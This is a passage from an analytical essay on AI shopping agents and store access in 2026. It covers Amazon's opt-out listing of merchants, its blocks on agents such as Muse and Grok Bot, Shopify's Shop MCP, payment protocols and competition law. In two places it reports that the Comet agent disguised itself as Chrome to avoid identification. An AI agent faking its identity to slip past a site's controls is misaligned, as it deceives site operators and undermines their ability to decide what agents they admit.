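An opt-out gives merchants a choice, but it has quite different results from asking first. Suppose that, out of 1,000 merchants, 100 would say yes if Amazon asked, 100 would say no, and 800 would never answer. Amazon could list 100 shops if it asked first, or 900 if it listed everybody and removed those who objected. The merchants who object also have to discover the listings before they can complain, and they have to deal with the orders in the meantime. Stewart had received about 16 orders before she planned to opt out. Emi Moon, who sells digital art, told Modern Retail that she wanted such programmes to be "opt-in versus opt-out".

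The comparison with delivery apps doesn't help Amazon. Some apps used to list restaurants without asking. California responded with a law, in force since 2021, that requires an app to have a restaurant's agreement before it arranges deliveries.

The charge that Amazon is inconsistent is only partly right. Meta declined when Amazon asked it to keep Muse out of Amazon's store, whereas Amazon says it removes merchants from Buy for Me if they ask. If the rule is that an agent's maker must stop when told to, Amazon follows it. Amazon does worse on giving notice, because it complained that Meta hadn't warned it about Muse, yet its own merchants had learned about Buy for Me from strange orders. Buy for Me is less disguised than Comet was, since its email address identifies it, while Comet looked like Chrome. But Buy for Me also copies a shop's products into Amazon's pages, sometimes wrongly, and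 Grok Bot does nothing like that to Amazon when it buys something there.

In November 2026 Amazon opened a free portal where merchants can connect their catalogues to Shop Direct themselves. In *Amazon Shop Direct*, Schock (2026) describes how merchants create an account, confirm their website and share their product data. He doesn't mention any promise by Amazon to stop listing shops that haven't joined.

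### When a customer can shop elsewhere

Musk's advice to buy from other sites suggests another answer to Amazon, which is that a store can't do much harm by refusing agents if its customers can easily leave. This is true for many purchases. Independent sellers account for more than 60% of sales in Amazon's store, and many of them also sell through other sites. If another site sells the same lamp for about the same price and delivers it about as soon, the customer can buy it there with little inconvenience, and Amazon loses the order.

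But Amazon may influence those other prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued Amazon in 2023. Among other things, it alleged that Amazon penalises sellers who offer lower prices on other sites, for example by making their products hard to find. Amazon disputes this. If the FTC is right, some sellers keep their prices up everywhere to protect their Amazon sales, and Grok Bot will find fewer bargains than Musk suggested.

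The advice did not help with @thecsguy's returns, but Amazon accepts most returns for about 30 days, so if he stopped buying there, he would soon have nothing left for the bot to return.

Subscriptions keep customers with a store for longer. A customer can move a regular toothpaste delivery to another shop, but if Amazon blocks the bot from the whole site, the customer has to cancel the old delivery without its help. A customer who has paid for a year of Prime also has a reason to keep ordering from Amazon until the year is over. Some goods, such as Amazon's own brands and many Kindle e-books, are available only from Amazon.

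Most customers whose agents are blocked can still order by hand in a few minutes. The people with the best claim against a block are those who find it hard to order by hand. A blind customer may find an agent much easier to use than a crowded results page, and "shop elsewhere" is poor advice to someone who wants the same choice of stores as everyone else.

### Shopify's open door

Shopify has instead made its system more open to shopping agents. Until June 2026 developers needed its approval to build them there. Shopify's *Agentic commerce for every developer* (2026) dropped that requirement, so a developer could register an agent's profile and start. On 13 October Shopify opened its catalogue further through Shop MCP, a service named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools.

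An agent that uses Shop MCP to buy the $40 lamp goes through roughly these steps:

1. It searches Shopify's catalogue and receives prices and stock as plain data. It needs no account or access key for a basic search.
2. It puts the lamp in a basket and opens the checkout of the shop that sells it.
3. The customer approves the amount and the payment method. Shopify won't place the order without this.
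4. The order appears in the merchant's records beside all the others, and the agent checks back to see whether the payment went through.

EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) stresses the approval step, which is stricter than Grok Bot's arrangement for saved cards. Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* (2026) adds that makers of agents no longer need individual agreements with Shopify. The service also covers shops that don't use Shopify's software. At those shops, the customer authorises the payment in Shopify's Shop app, and the agent gets a single-use card number for the checkout. This solves the payment problem, but it wouldn't get a bot past Amazon's block.

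Shopify can be this open because it earns its money from the merchants who use its software, and they still make the sale when an agent does the buying. But Shopify may come to share some of Amazon's interests, since it plans "promoted placements" that would let developers earn revenue when their agents' recommendations lead to sales.

Shopify's merchants haven't had much say either. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* describes a separate set of tools for agents that run in the shopper's own browser. The tools let an agent search a shop and fill a basket without reading the page's code and imitating clicks, and merchants have nothing to install. On 28 September Shopify extended them to the checkout, where an agent can place the order once the buyer confirms it (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*). McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify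 lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, found no instructions for turning them off. In September Google likewise made eligible products from Shopify merchants automatically available to buy in its AI search and its Gemini assistant. According to Neely, merchants can switch that off, but earlier in the year they had to apply to join.

Shopify and Amazon each decide for their sellers whether to admit agents. Shopify admits them and Amazon does not, so an Amazon seller who would welcome Grok Bot's orders cannot accept them there. Shopify's choice probably does less damage than Buy for Me did, because the merchants are already its customers and the agent uses their own checkout with their current prices.

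Amazon does let in some outside AI systems on agreed terms. On 23 September, three days after it began blocking Muse, it announced a plugin that brings its Seller Assistant into other AI tools, including a test version for Anthropic's Claude. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant* (Westmoreland, 2026) presents the plugin as a way for sellers to use their Amazon data in the tools they already have. Allowing this was an easier decision for Amazon, because a plugin that helps sellers set prices and restock doesn't threaten its advertising business.

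### Proving identity and paying

An agent's stated name is easy to fake, as Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string showed. A digital signature is harder to fake. The agent's maker creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each page request with the secret key, and the store checks the signature against the published key. A match shows that the request came from somebody who holds the secret key. OpenAI has used this method for ChatGPT's agent since 2025. A signature can identify who runs the agent, but not whether the customer approved the purchase or whether the agent shops well.

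Payment standards deal with the customer's approval of a purchase. OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, along with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature. The store sends the agent its current price and delivery options, the customer approves, and the agent passes on a payment token limited to that store and a maximum amount. The store charges the token and remains the seller, so it is still responsible for returns.

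The protocol's first big use went badly. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025 and had ended the trial by March 2026. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that users completed purchases inside ChatGPT at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's site. Some of that gap may exist because people who click through are probably keener to buy. Walmart has since put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where customers sign in to their Walmart accounts and pay in Walmart's system. Amazon could accept a similar arrangement more easily than it could accept Grok Bot, because its own assistant would stay between the customer and the store.

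OpenAI is still pursuing payments. In November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets eligible US subscribers link a credit card and approve an agent's purchases with a biometric check such as a fingerprint, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

Google's rival standard is the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify and introduced in January 2026. It covers everything from finding a product to dealing with problems after delivery. Amazon and Meta both joined its technical council on 24 April, and Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) said in its announcement that the industry was converging on the protocol as "the single open standard". Five months later, Amazon blocked Meta's agent. A shared standard sets out how an agent and a store communicate, but leaves each store free to refuse.

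Analysts had expected this. Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail in April that joining didn't mean Amazon was changing course, and that the company might want to be ready in case the standard caught on. Sucharita Kodali of the research firm Forrester thought Amazon would learn what Google was doing. In Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026), she predicted "an arms race" if shopping through agents really takes off.

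By October, companies including Meta and Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service, were developing another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses in general (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026).

| Standard | Companies behind it | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI, Stripe | Published; OpenAI has retreated from the checkout it was built for |
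| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target, Wayfair; since April also Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Stripe | In use for purchases in Google's AI search and Gemini |
| Standard for personal agents | Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart | In development |

SpaceX isn't among the companies named for any of these standards. It could still use an open one, but it has no part in writing the rules. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, in which case Grok Bot would have to support several. AI companies seem worried about this. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) says that rivals are reportedly working together on protocols so their agents can communicate.

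### Which rules could settle the matter

No regulator or legislature appears to have ordered a store to admit shopping agents in 2026, so for now contract law matters most. The appeals court left Amazon free to enforce its Conditions of Use against customers, and an airline case suggests how it might also enforce them against an agent's maker. In 2021 a federal court in Texas barred the travel site Kiwi.com from selling Southwest Airlines tickets without permission. Southwest had sent Kiwi its terms and told it to stop, and the court thought Kiwi had probably accepted the terms by continuing to use the site. Amazon could make the same argument against SpaceX, particularly if it first gives SpaceX similar notice. SpaceX would answer that its customers use the store and that it only supplies the tool.

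Competition law could override such terms, but American courts seldom force a company to deal with a rival. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist is generally free to choose its business partners. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski areas withdrew from a joint ticket that it had sold with a competitor for years. Amazon's situation is different because it has no known agreement with SpaceX to withdraw from and let Grok Bot in for only a few weeks, perhaps without noticing.

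SpaceX would also have to show that Amazon has monopoly power. Amazon's share of nearly 40% of US online spending is lower than courts usually require, so the case would depend on a narrower definition of the market. The FTC's suit uses one, "online superstores", and a win on that point would help later plaintiffs, although the suit isn't about agents. Amazon would face much more legal risk if it made the decision jointly with other retailers than if it acted alone. If several large retailers agreed to shut out an agent, they could face a claim of an illegal boycott, so members of a standards council have good reason to keep their decisions about access separate.

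The European Union has stricter rules. Its Digital Markets Act applies to Amazon's marketplace and requires Amazon to let customers, or companies they authorise, obtain the data from their activity there. An agent could use this rule to see past orders, but the act doesn't expressly give it the right to place new ones.

A new law could go further, with European banking rules as a model. Under EU payment rules, a bank must let a licensed payment company start a payment from a customer's online account at the customer's request, even if the company has no contract with the bank. The company must identify itself, and the bank can refuse access if it has evidence of fraud. A similar rule for stores would require agents to identify themselves, as Amazon wants, but Amazon could no longer choose whether to take part.

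Stores would object that a bank holds the customer's own money, while Amazon sells goods that the customer can often buy elsewhere. The objection is fair for the lamp but weak for @thecsguy's returns, because Amazon already has his money and only Amazon can refund it. A legislature could therefore require stores to admit identified agents for returns, cancellations and existing subscriptions, but let stores refuse new orders from agents. This would restrict stores much less than a general right of entry, and it would cover the cases where Musk's advice doesn't help.
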